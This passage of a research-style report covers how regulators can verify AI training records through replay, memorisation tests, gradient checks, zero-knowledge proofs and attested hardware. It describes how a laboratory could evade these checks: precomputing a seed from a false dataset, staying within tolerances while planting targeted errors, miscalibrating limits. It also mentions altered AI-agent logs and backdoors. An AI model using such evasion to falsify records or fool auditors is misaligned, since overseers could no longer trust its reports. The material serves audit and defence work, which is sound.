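so the checker finds at least one with a probability of about 67%. The table gives the chances for other numbers.

| Segments replayed | 1 false segment | 5 false segments | 10 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 25 | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

These figures hold only if replaying a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, ten replays have a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten false segments, and a 5% chance of finding the false segment if there is only one.

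Sampling therefore works well if a laboratory cheats throughout the run, but poorly if it cheats only once. The checker would have to replay 95 segments, almost the whole run, to have a 95% chance of finding segment 63.

Shorter segments make false records easier to catch. If the laboratory saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, the run would have 1,000 segments, and the 100 steps on novels-b would fill ten of them. A checker who replays 100 short segments does the same amount of computing as before, but the chance of replaying at least one false segment rises from 10% to 65%. The checkpoints would take ten times the storage, which for model-a means 84 terabytes instead of 8.4.

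### Why an honest rerun ends in different weights

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 to get 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

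In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give an example of how the order of addition can change a result. When they add 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2, then round to a 16-bit format common in AI, they get either 23.375 or 23.390625.

Training mostly happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in how many computing units they have and how quickly they fetch data from memory, so they split the sums differently and add the parts in a different order, which can slightly change the result. These small differences can build up because every training step depends on the one before it. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU with the right software settings, but they got a different model when they moved the run to another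 type. Such models can have similar overall accuracy and still disagree about many individual cases.

A checker with different hardware therefore can't expect the replayed weights to match the recorded ones exactly, and has to decide how large a difference to accept. Choi and colleagues divide the difference by the distance that the weights moved during the segment:

```
error = distance from replayed end to recorded end
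        ------------------------------------------
              distance moved in the segment
```

Suppose the weights move 10 units in segment 63 and honest reruns differ by up to 0.2 units. To avoid rejecting honest runs, the checker accepts differences of up to 0.5 units, or 5% of the movement. If a laboratory does something undeclared that shifts the weights by 0.4 units, it will still pass.

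The tolerance also applies anew to each segment, because each replay starts from the laboratory's own checkpoint rather than from the end of the previous replay. A hundred shifts of 0.4 units in the same direction could add up to 40 units, although later training might undo some of that. A tighter tolerance reduces this possible drift but makes an honest laboratory more likely to fail.

### Proof-of-Learning, 2021 and 2022

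Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the first well-known scheme of this kind, *Proof-of-Learning*, so that a model's owner could prove in a dispute over theft that they had trained it. Someone who spreads training over many untrusted computers could also use it to check the results.

The trainer keeps a list of which examples went into each step and saves intermediate weights. The verifier reruns some of the steps and accepts the record if the weights come out close enough. A thief who has the final weights and even the dataset still lacks the sequence of weights between the random start and the end. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards to a plausible sequence takes at least as much computing as training a model, so the thief would gain nothing by it.

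*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) soon refuted the argument by showing that false records could pass the checks. All seven original authors were part of the team, which concluded that provable robustness will have to wait for a better theory of how deep learning works.

### Snapshots that the chips take themselves

The laboratory is harder to catch than the thief, because it has the true record and can alter it instead of inventing one. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* defines this harder problem, which it calls proof of training transcript. The checker must almost always accept the true record within a fixed computing budget. A forger must have little chance of getting a substantially different record accepted, even if they know the true one and spend more computing than the original run took. The difference is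 measured by how many data points and settings differ, so a change to one segment in a hundred might be too small to count.

Shavit proposes several ways to make forgery harder but does not solve this problem. The trainer could be required to commit to the data and settings before training begins, when nobody knows which weights will result. The trainer could also be required to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a public random number generator, so that it can't pass off a half-trained model as an untrained one. The checker can also keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the trainer has to hand over the record without knowing all the tests it must pass.

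The most unusual proposal is to take evidence directly from the chips. A large model is spread over many chips, each holding part of the weights in its memory. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy its part of the weights to storage, and save a digest of that copy where the laboratory can't change it. The laboratory would later have to supply weights that match the digest and a training record that leads to them. The moments have to be random because otherwise the laboratory could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

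Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, inspectors at a company with 1,000 chips would need to examine about 243 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3 within a month. For a run about thirty times larger, seven chips a year would be enough, because it would keep more chips busy for longer.

This could reveal a training job that the laboratory never logged, which replaying recorded segments can't do. But it needs chips with secure built-in software and a register of their owners, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Shavit also sees no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

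Replay also makes secrecy harder to keep, because the checker needs the weights and data. Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The laboratory would bring its files there, the cluster would compare them with the digests and replay the segments, and only the verdict would leave the cluster.

### Testing what the model remembers

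Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, looked for tests cheap enough to run on every segment. They noticed that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that the advantage then fades. They measure this with the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better:

```
memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on this text
```

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.20 throughout. A page from segment 63 also has a loss of 3.20 at checkpoint 62, but 3.12 at checkpoint 63. Its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.08, which suggests that the model trained on it between the two checkpoints. A drop on one page could be a coincidence, so the checker averages over many pages.

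Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of a text peaked at the first checkpoint after the training segment that contained it. They found the same pattern in the Pythia models, whose makers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

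They then falsified records of their own GPT-2 runs in several ways:

| What they did | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the segments before it |
| Filled a gap with checkpoints calculated by blending two real ones | The memorisation peaks were missing, although the scores on unseen text looked normal |
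| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | Too many of the declared texts showed no jump in memorisation |
| Secretly added 50% more of the same kind of text, or 5% of program code | The weights moved unusually far, and a replay ended elsewhere; the memory test found nothing |

The memory test missed the added data because a checker can only test for texts listed in the record. If the laboratory replaced novels-a with novels-b in segment 63, the model at checkpoint 63 won't have memorized novels-a, and the test will probably flag the segment without any replay. Random sampling has only a 10% chance of catching it. If the laboratory trained on both, the test will find the declared novels and pass the segment.

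Choi and colleagues also tie the order of the data to its content. The training program has to derive its random seed from the digests of all the data:

```
seed = H( H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ ... ‖ H(dn) ‖ r )
```

Here d1 to dn are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the laboratory may choose so that it can run several experiments. The seed sets the starting weights and shuffles the data. If the laboratory trains honestly and later replaces novels-b with novels-a in the record, the seed changes. This changes the declared data order in all 100 segments, so none of the segments would match the checkpoints any more.

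A laboratory that plans its lie can avoid this by computing the seed from the false dataset before the run starts, then following the resulting order everywhere except in segment 63. The rule also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before the run.

The new tests, run on 1% of the data, use about 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting replays. Choi and colleagues call the tests heuristics and list what they miss, including small amounts of added data, hidden backdoors and false settings. They say their method can't yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a few books. Srivastava and colleagues note that the memory test depends on models overfitting for a while, which may not always happen.

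The checker also needs hardware that can rerun the segments it selects, which may be hard to get if the laboratory uses special chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could rerun a suspicious segment itself and save checkpoints more often. The checker would then pick one of the shorter pieces and, if necessary, repeat the request until a piece is small enough to replay.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

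Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the need for a tolerance. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers, which have many spare digits, and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding can fail to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a result lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose both round to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU gets 2.5001, which rounds to 3, while the auditor's gets 2.4999, which rounds to 2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs "up" for this result so that the auditor also rounds up.

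The auditor can't copy every rounding decision, though. Suppose the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999. Both should round to 3, but the trainer rounds down to get there, and an auditor who also rounded down would get 2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for results near a rounding boundary and marks the rest "ignore".

Srivastava and colleagues tested this method by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. In both cases, the trainer and auditor ended with exactly the same weights for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. Rounding without the log did not produce identical weights. With the log, the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 results per training step.

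If a rerun can reproduce the weights exactly, the two sides can compare digests instead of weights. If the auditor reruns the whole training and gets a different final digest, the two sides can look for the first disagreement by repeated halving. They compare checkpoint 50, then 75 if those match, then 62 if the digests at 75 differ, and so on. For 100 checkpoints this takes about seven comparisons. If they agree on checkpoint 62 and disagree on 63, a judge has to rerun only the segment between them to see who is right.

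The method adds considerable time and storage. With an unoptimised prototype, the trainer's work took 20% to 40% longer and the auditor's took 30% to 70% longer. The rounding log for GPT-2 took 20 megabytes per step after compression, which would come to 200 gigabytes over 10,000 steps. Saving the weights at every step would have taken about 140 times as much storage, but few laboratories would do that anyway. The method has not yet been adapted to training spread across many machines, which large models need.

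A dishonest trainer can still choose the direction of a few close decisions and so choose among slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to produce a model the client would reject, since all of these models come from the declared data and settings, but they want more research on it.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, also uses a tolerance but measures a different quantity. It is for a company that hires a provider to fine-tune a model. The company publishes the starting model, the settings, and the data and its order. After training, the provider commits to its checkpoints, and a committee replays a random sample of the training segments.

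At the end of a replayed segment, each committee member has two sets of weights, their own and the provider's. They feed both models the same batch of data and compute the gradients, which show how the error responds to each weight. Then they compare the two sets of gradients number by number. Su and colleagues prefer gradients because training programs often limit or scale down the change to the weights, which can make a deviation look smaller than it was.

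They also avoid summing up the differences in one figure, because a large deviation in a few places could disappear in it. Instead, they sort the differences and set a limit at each of many percentiles. Here is an example with three percentiles and invented units:

| | Median difference | 90th percentile | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest values in honest replays | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Limit, three times as high | 3 | 12 | 60 |
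| Segment under test | 2 | 15 | 30 |

The committee rejects this segment because 15 is above the limit of 12, even though the other two values are within their limits. The real check uses more than 20 percentiles and applies them to both absolute and relative differences.

The limits come from a calibration before the provider starts. Someone honestly trains a few segments, for example five, and replays them on different GPUs. Su and colleagues used ten types, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. For each gradient number, they took the largest difference between honest runs, then calculated percentiles of these differences. In the tests against cheating, they tripled those percentiles. Honest differences are usually larger early in training, so limits from the first steps tend to be loose later.

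### How often OVIG was wrong

Su and colleagues tested the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. They mostly checked a small part of each model, such as one block containing 25 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly 4 billion weights.

When limits calibrated on 100 steps were applied without tripling to the next 3,000 honest steps, the highest false rejection rate was 0.433%. When tripled limits were reused after a change to the dataset, text length, trained layers or GPU, the average rate was 0.055%. However, limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems wrongly rejected 1.1% of the segments from a general instruction dataset.

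Even a 1.1% false rejection rate can matter, because a provider loses its payment if a single segment is rejected. If errors are independent, an honest provider whose audit covers 25 segments would fail about a quarter of the time. A regulator should therefore replay a rejected segment again, preferably on the same type of GPU as the original run, before accusing anyone.

OVIG caught all four simple forms of cheating in the tests, in which the provider left out a tenth of a batch, reused old gradients, calculated with less precision than it had declared, or altered the input. In each test, 200 of 1,000 segments were false, and the committee's check rejected exactly those 200.

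The harder test was a provider that knows the limits and tries to stay within them while pushing the model towards particular wrong answers. With no check at all, this succeeded for 86% of the targets on Qwen3-4B and for all of them on ResNet-152 and BERT-large. Ordinary benchmarks hardly noticed. In a longer run, the accuracy of ResNet-152 fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, although all ten planted errors worked. Under OVIG's limits, none succeeded. Su and colleagues gave the same task to a check in the style of Proof-of-Learning, which measures the overall distance between the weights:

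| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B, weight distance | BERT-large, weight distance | ResNet-152, weight distance | All three, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the manipulation succeeded without exceeding the limit. They rise with segment length because honest replays drift further apart, so the checker has to allow larger differences. A check based on Choi and colleagues' memory test did no better than no check, and the manipulation succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B. That comparison is a little unfair, since Choi and colleagues designed their tests to catch larger lies. Su and colleagues also built these versions of the rival methods themselves.

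### What OVIG costs and takes for granted

Su and colleagues modelled the computing needed to check a million steps of fine-tuning on 25 million weights in Qwen3-4B. With 2,000 steps per segment, five committee members and 5% of the segments replayed, checking added 14.3% to the computing, not counting calibration. A regulator might plan for more, because five members who each repeat 5% of the steps together run a quarter as many steps as the original run.

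The provider's stored evidence shrank from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes, a factor of 1,996. The 100 terabytes is for a checkpoint after every step, so a laboratory that already saves one every 100 steps would shrink its storage by a factor of about 20. The calculation uses an optimizer that keeps no running averages, and checkpoints would be about three times as large with Adam, which does keep them.

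Long segments save storage but make a single false one harder to catch. The million steps form 500 segments, and the committee replays 25 of them, so one false segment escapes replay 95% of the time. The 0% in the table above applies only to replayed segments. To deter cheating, Su and colleagues have the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if a segment fails. In their example, a deposit of $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable when the committee replays 5% of the segments, and $2,436 when it replays 1%.

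A deposit may work for a provider that wants to save on electricity. But a laboratory that could lose a copyright suit over novels-b has far more to gain from cheating, and the deposit would have to be larger the more a laboratory could gain.

OVIG also assumes that most of the committee is honest and that someone calibrated the limits honestly. In Su and colleagues' setting, the provider is the suspect and the customer arranges the calibration. When a laboratory reports on its own training, the laboratory is the suspect, so the regulator should do the calibrating. Otherwise the laboratory could measure its "honest" differences on a badly configured machine and get limits wide enough to hide a dataset.

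OVIG checks only for deviations that show in the gradients, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state. They warn that the limits may no longer be valid after a large change to the model, software or hardware. OVIG also doesn't protect private data during an audit, so a laboratory with confidential data would still need something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

### Replaying a simulation

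A simulation is often easier to replay exactly. If the consultant's flood model runs on one processor with fixed software, a replay from the day 60 snapshot should give the recorded digest for day 63. The check needs no tolerance, and changing a single water level in the record will cause a mismatch.

Large climate models rarely allow exact replay for long, because their operators keep changing the code and moving it to new computers. When the results no longer match to the last bit, scientists have to find out whether the cause is a mistake or the model's natural variability. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) warns that experts may then fall back on slow and subjective comparisons. The usual alternative is to test whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones.

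The Community Earth System Model, a widely used American climate model, has a test for this. *HECT* (2020) describes how its developers run a trusted version many times, changing the starting temperatures by only about 10⁻¹⁴ in each run. The atmosphere is chaotic, so these tiny differences grow into different weather. This set of runs, called an ensemble, shows how much the results can vary when nothing is wrong.

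The developers then make a few runs with the new code or computer and check whether the results are consistent with the ensemble. Temperature, humidity and wind tend to change together, so comparing them one by one would count the same difference several times. According to *Climate-model Ensemble Consistency Testing*, the test instead uses principal component analysis, which combines related variables into a smaller number of separate patterns. The new runs fail if they fall outside the ensemble's usual range on too many patterns.

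Milroy, Baker and colleagues, in *Nine time steps*, made the test need much less computation by stopping the atmosphere model after nine steps. By then the runs have spread out enough to show the natural variability. *HECT* trains a program to tell trusted runs from new ones, without having to average over the globe or look only at the last step. If the program does better than guessing, the two sets differ in the regions and at the times where it succeeds.

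This test suits a regulator who wants to know whether the consultant's new computer still runs the same flood model. It is a poor check on a single result because any plausible run will pass. The consultant could report the outcome of seed 212 as the outcome of seed 7041, and it would still fit the ensemble. An exact replay with seed 7041 would expose the swap, but it couldn't reveal that the consultant had picked a favourable seed out of 500.

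## Checking a record by cryptographic proof or trusted hardware

A checker who replays segment 63 needs the weights and the data, which the laboratory may want to keep secret, and has to tolerate small differences between honest runs. A zero-knowledge proof can remove both difficulties, but it takes far more computing. Attested hardware needs much less computing than a proof, but the checker has to trust the company that made the chips.

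### What a proof of training establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies this to a type of decision-tree model, defines a proof of training by three properties. An honest trainer can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset that the stated algorithm turns into the committed model. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond their commitments.

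For segment 63, the proof would look like this:

```
public:  the training program and its settings
         commitments to checkpoint 62, checkpoint 63 and the data
secret:  both checkpoints and the data
claim:   the program turns checkpoint 62 and the data
         into checkpoint 63
```

The claim is exact, so a dishonest laboratory has no margin of error to exploit. But the proof works with whole numbers, while GPUs train with rounded decimals. The systems measured in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) all convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers first. A checkpoint from an ordinary training run would probably not satisfy the claim, so the laboratory would have to train with the proof's arithmetic from the start.

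These commitments also differ from the SHA-256 digests in entry 63. The laboratory should log both the commitment and the digest when it saves a checkpoint. A regulator who never sees the file would still need evidence that the two belong to the same checkpoint.

### Checking a long sum with a few questions

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and each number in the result is a long sum. Many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the laboratory has committed to four secret numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and claims that they add up to 10. This formula gives the four numbers when x and y are 0 or 1:

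```
f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
```

The check then takes two rounds:

1. The laboratory adds up the formula for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The regulator tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 + 7 = 10, and picks a random x, say 5. The new claim is 3 + 4 × 5 = 23.
2. The laboratory sends the formula for x = 5, which is 11 + y. The regulator checks that 11 + 12 = 23 and picks a random y, say 3. The new claim is 14.

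Finally, the laboratory uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 3) really is 14.

If the laboratory claims a total of 11 instead, it has to send a false formula in the first round, such as 4 + 3x. At x = 5 this gives 19, while the true value is 23, so the laboratory has to defend another false claim. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the laboratory gets away with the lie in a round only if the regulator happens to pick the value of x where they meet. Real systems choose x from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so this practically never happens.

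A sum of a million numbers needs only 20 rounds. Real proofs also mask the formulas above, which would otherwise reveal information about the secret numbers. For operations such as exponentials, the laboratory proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

The regulator doesn't have to be online. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving fine-tuning, replaces the regulator's random choices with digests of everything the prover has committed to so far, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

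### Whether the committed data are the right data

A valid proof for segment 63 would show that the training used the committed dataset, but not what that dataset contained. If the laboratory commits to novels-b and labels the commitment "novels-a", the proof will still pass.

One remedy is for someone else to vouch for the data. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties its proof to a dataset that a designated authority has authenticated. For example, the publisher of novels-a could give the regulator its own commitment to the text, and the regulator could require a proof that uses that commitment. This is harder for text collected from the web, because perhaps nobody outside the laboratory has an identical copy.

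The regulator can also ask questions about the hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. An auditor can then request any calculation on them and get the answer with another proof. For example, the regulator might ask how many sentences from a certain novel are in the dataset, but it has to know which novel to look for, and a search for exact sentences would miss a paraphrased copy.

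The proof for segment 63 also does not show how checkpoint 62 was produced. If the laboratory trained on novels-b in segment 40 but can prove only segment 63, the forbidden data will have influenced the model without appearing in any proof. A complete history needs a proof for every segment and for the starting weights.

### What it costs to prove a training step

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights. Proving 10,000 such steps one after another would take 102 days, according to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

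Liao and colleagues proved training steps for much larger models by using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. On one data-centre GPU, proving a step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 5 to 13 minutes per step in total, a segment of 100 steps would take between 8 and 22 hours.

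Each of these steps used a single training example. With 32 examples per step, the same segment would take between ten days and a month if proving time grew in proportion. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. They attribute the slowdown partly to the large numbers used in proof calculations and partly to the need to account for every intermediate result. For one step of a 7-billion-weight model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

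Verifying a proof takes less time than generating it, but reports differ on how much less. Liao and colleagues verified each proof in under 4 seconds, or about 1.5% of the proving time. When Xia and colleagues measured the same system, verification took between 14% and 31% of the proving time. The two papers share an author but differ in their test settings.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival system that appears to be much faster, with a reported time of 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step. The figure is hard to compare with the others because Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as unreported.

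None of these results would let the laboratory prove how it trained model-a, because ordinary training changes all 7 billion weights at every step. For now, proofs of training steps are more realistic for short fine-tuning runs, such as the one that produced model-a-legal.

### Proving a score with zkLLMPoT

zkLLMPoT, published by Liang and colleagues in October 2026, proves how a finished checkpoint scores on text that an auditor chooses. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the system doesn't prove the individual training steps, so the work needed to produce a proof doesn't grow with the length of the training run.

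Suppose the regulator suspects that checkpoint 100 has learned novels-b. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Commit.** The regulator decides what to measure, here the loss, and which values are acceptable. The laboratory fixes the calculation and commits to the weights.
2. **Challenge.** Only now does the regulator choose a page of novels-b and send it.
3. **Proof.** The laboratory runs the model on the page, reports the loss and proves that the committed weights produce exactly this value.

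The order matters because a laboratory that knew the page in advance could prepare a checkpoint that scores suspiciously badly on it. An unusually low loss would suggest that the model has memorised the page. Choi and colleagues' memory test relies on the same signal, but here the regulator doesn't get the weights.

The result is still a score, so a low loss on one page doesn't show which dataset the page came from, and the laboratory may have used the page even if the loss is normal. The laboratory could also commit to a clean model and give its customers another one.

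For a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion. They report that verification takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers with the dimensions of real models, and added up the results. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. They state that the prototype can join the operations into one proof, but the published times don't come from a complete proof of a real model.

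The times also exclude making the commitments. Committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and, at the reported rate, would take about half an hour for 13 billion weights. The laboratory can reuse this commitment for later audits of the same checkpoint, but each audit needs new commitments to the intermediate results.

### How a chip vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Some Intel and AMD server processors include such environments, and NVIDIA's newer GPUs offer a similar mode.

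The processor can also tell an outsider what is running inside. At launch, the hardware computes a digest of the loaded software, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that derives from a secret in the chip. The result is an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the person who receives it:

- The chip maker's certificates confirm the signature.
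- The measurement matches that of a program the person has approved.
- The attestation contains a random number that the person has just sent, so it can't be an old one.

Attestation itself takes little time. *EnclaveX* (2026) needed about 1.2 seconds for a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU.

### Atlas, from dataset to log

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses attestations to build a history of a model. All three authors work at Intel Labs, and their prototype relies on Intel's hardware.

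In segment 63, Atlas would compute the digest of every input, including the dataset and checkpoint 62, and compare the digests with known-good values in a log. It would then run the training in the isolated environment and compute the digest of checkpoint 63. Atlas would put these digests into a record with details of the hardware, software and settings, and sign the record with a key generated inside the environment. An engineer typing "novels-a" would not change the digest of the file that the program read.

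Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the model back to its data. If the laboratory trains segment 63 on an ordinary machine and brings the result back, checkpoint 63 has no such record, and the chain has a gap.

Atlas stores the records and the known-good values in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, and relies on the log's operator to keep the right values. If the operator accepts the digest of novels-b as the known-good value for novels-a, every later check will pass, as it would with a mislabelled commitment.

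Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in tests that Spoczynski and colleagues call preliminary. They fine-tuned only small models and acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs was still a problem.

Newer GPUs have partly closed this gap. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without protection on a machine with eight B200 GPUs. Protection added 10% to 13% overhead to training, because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other, but only about 1% to 3% to running a finished model with the right software settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures. They tested a single machine, whereas a large training run needs many, and they didn't examine whether the protection is secure.

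Owners of older GPUs can combine attestation with replay. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an isolated environment on the main processor keeps the model and the optimizer state. An unprotected GPU does the heavy calculations, and the isolated program repeats a random sample of them.

The same hardware could record the consultant's flood simulation, since it measures programs regardless of what they compute. But an attestation of one run wouldn't show the runs that the consultant discarded.

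### Whom the hardware asks outsiders to trust

An attestation depends on the chip maker's keys. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the maker knows either the signing key or the secret the machine derives it from. A dishonest maker, or a thief with the maker's keys, could vouch for a machine that isolates nothing.

The isolation also has to withstand the machine's owner. This is the greater problem for the laboratory's regulator, because the laboratory owns the machines and can have unsupervised access to them for months. *Kettle* (2026), which uses attestation to record how software was built, counts administrators and data-centre staff as possible attackers, but it excludes invasive physical attacks by the operator, which can break the protection. Atlas also excludes physical attacks, as well as side channels, which leak information through such things as timing or power use.

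*TEE Anchor* responds to physical attacks by adding an organisation's endorsement to the chip maker's. The regulator could also require the laboratory to rent attested machines in another company's data centre. This keeps the laboratory's staff away from the hardware unless that company helps them.

Finally, someone has to read the measured software. *Kettle* acknowledges that attestation can't establish what a program is meant to do. A training program might open novels-a, as declared, and then fetch novels-b over the network, and its measurement would still be correct. The measurement also covers only the software at launch, so it wouldn't change if someone exploited a bug later.

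### Replay, proof and attested hardware compared

| | What it shows | Extra cost | Who sees the weights and data | What the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of sampled segments | The sampled segments lead to roughly the recorded checkpoints | 14% more computing in Su and colleagues' example | The checker | The checker, the tolerance and the random choice of segments |
| Proof of training steps | The stated program turns the committed data and starting weights into the committed result | About 1,000 times the computing of a LoRA step | Nobody outside the laboratory | The cryptography, the proof software and the label on the data |
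| Proof of a score | A committed checkpoint has this score on the auditor's text | Minutes per audit, plus up to half an hour to commit to the weights | Nobody outside the laboratory | The cryptography, the proof software and the link to the model in use |
| Attested hardware | A genuine chip launched this program, which recorded these input and output files | 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs | Nobody outside the laboratory | The chip maker, the isolation, the measured software and the label on the data |

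For a model the size of model-a, the realistic options today are replay and attested hardware, and a regulator has good reason to ask for both. A laboratory that defeats the chip's isolation can sign a false record for segment 63, but replaying that segment on the regulator's own machines could still expose it. A replay of a few sampled segments will probably miss segment 63, while attestation covers all 100.

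The laboratory has to install the attested hardware before training starts, because a chip can only attest to the training segments it ran. Replay can begin after a dispute arises, as long as the laboratory has kept the checkpoints and the data.

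## Auditing a history and reading the signs of falsification

A regulator who can replay segments or demand attested hardware must still decide what to check and in what order. The order matters because a laboratory that supplies both the log and the log head can make almost any history pass the checks. Suppose that witnesses have signed a log head every midnight since the run began, and that the regulator sends an auditor in July 2026, after the laboratory has finished all 100 segments.

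### The audit in order

The auditor contacts the witnesses before the laboratory. By prior arrangement, each witness provides the latest log head it signed under the log name and key that the regulator recorded before the run. The auditor needs signatures from five of the seven witnesses on the same log head. The auditor then downloads the full log from the laboratory and recomputes the top digest. If the result doesn't match the signed log head, the laboratory has supplied a different log or a damaged copy.

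Next, the auditor collects every older log head that anyone kept, including the regulator's own, those that customers received with their proofs, and any on a blockchain. Because the auditor has the full log, they can check these without consistency proofs from the laboratory. For a log head that covers 62 entries, they hash the first 62 entries and compare the result with the log head. If one genuine log head doesn't match, the history was changed, even if all the others match.

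The auditor then hashes the checkpoints, datasets and data-order files. Hashing all 100 full checkpoints of model-a would take about two hours at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for their largest model. The auditor also reads the data-order files, because entry 63 could name novels-a but contain the digest of a file that lists texts from novels-b.

Amendments and approvals need a human reader. For each amendment, the auditor checks the votes and the waiting time against the rule table that applied when someone proposed it, and reads what each member claims to have checked. Even the honest version of entry 63 cites waiver W-12, which had expired several days before the segment ran. All the digests match, so software that checks only the cryptography would miss the expired waiver.

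To find gaps, the auditor checks that the segments cover steps 1 to 10,000, that each starts from the checkpoint before it, and that every recorded start has an end. They also look for missing idle messages and late log heads. The auditor should list what they did not read, because the unread records may contain incidents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which searched its records for security incidents and found one from January only after examining sessions that the search had left out.

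The auditor chooses which segments to replay only at this point. The auditor uses a public random value to pick ten, then adds every segment with an amended entry, a missing file or a late log head. The report should keep the two groups separate, because only the random sample supports an estimate for the segments that nobody replayed. The auditor also runs Choi and colleagues' memory test on all 100 segments.

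### Records that other people keep

The last task is to compare the log with records outside the laboratory's control. This matters even if the log reads well, because careful reading is a weak check. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested it on the logs of AI coding agents. They altered 115 logs in one place each and mixed them with the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

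Checking the log against a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues had a separate program list the messages that passed between the agent software and the model. Comparing this list with the log revealed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, had left some of the model's requests out of 19 of its 28 logs because of a software fault, not tampering. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove fraud.

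The laboratory's auditor will rarely have a second record this detailed. The table lists some cruder ones.

| Outside record | What it could show about segment 63 | Why it may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
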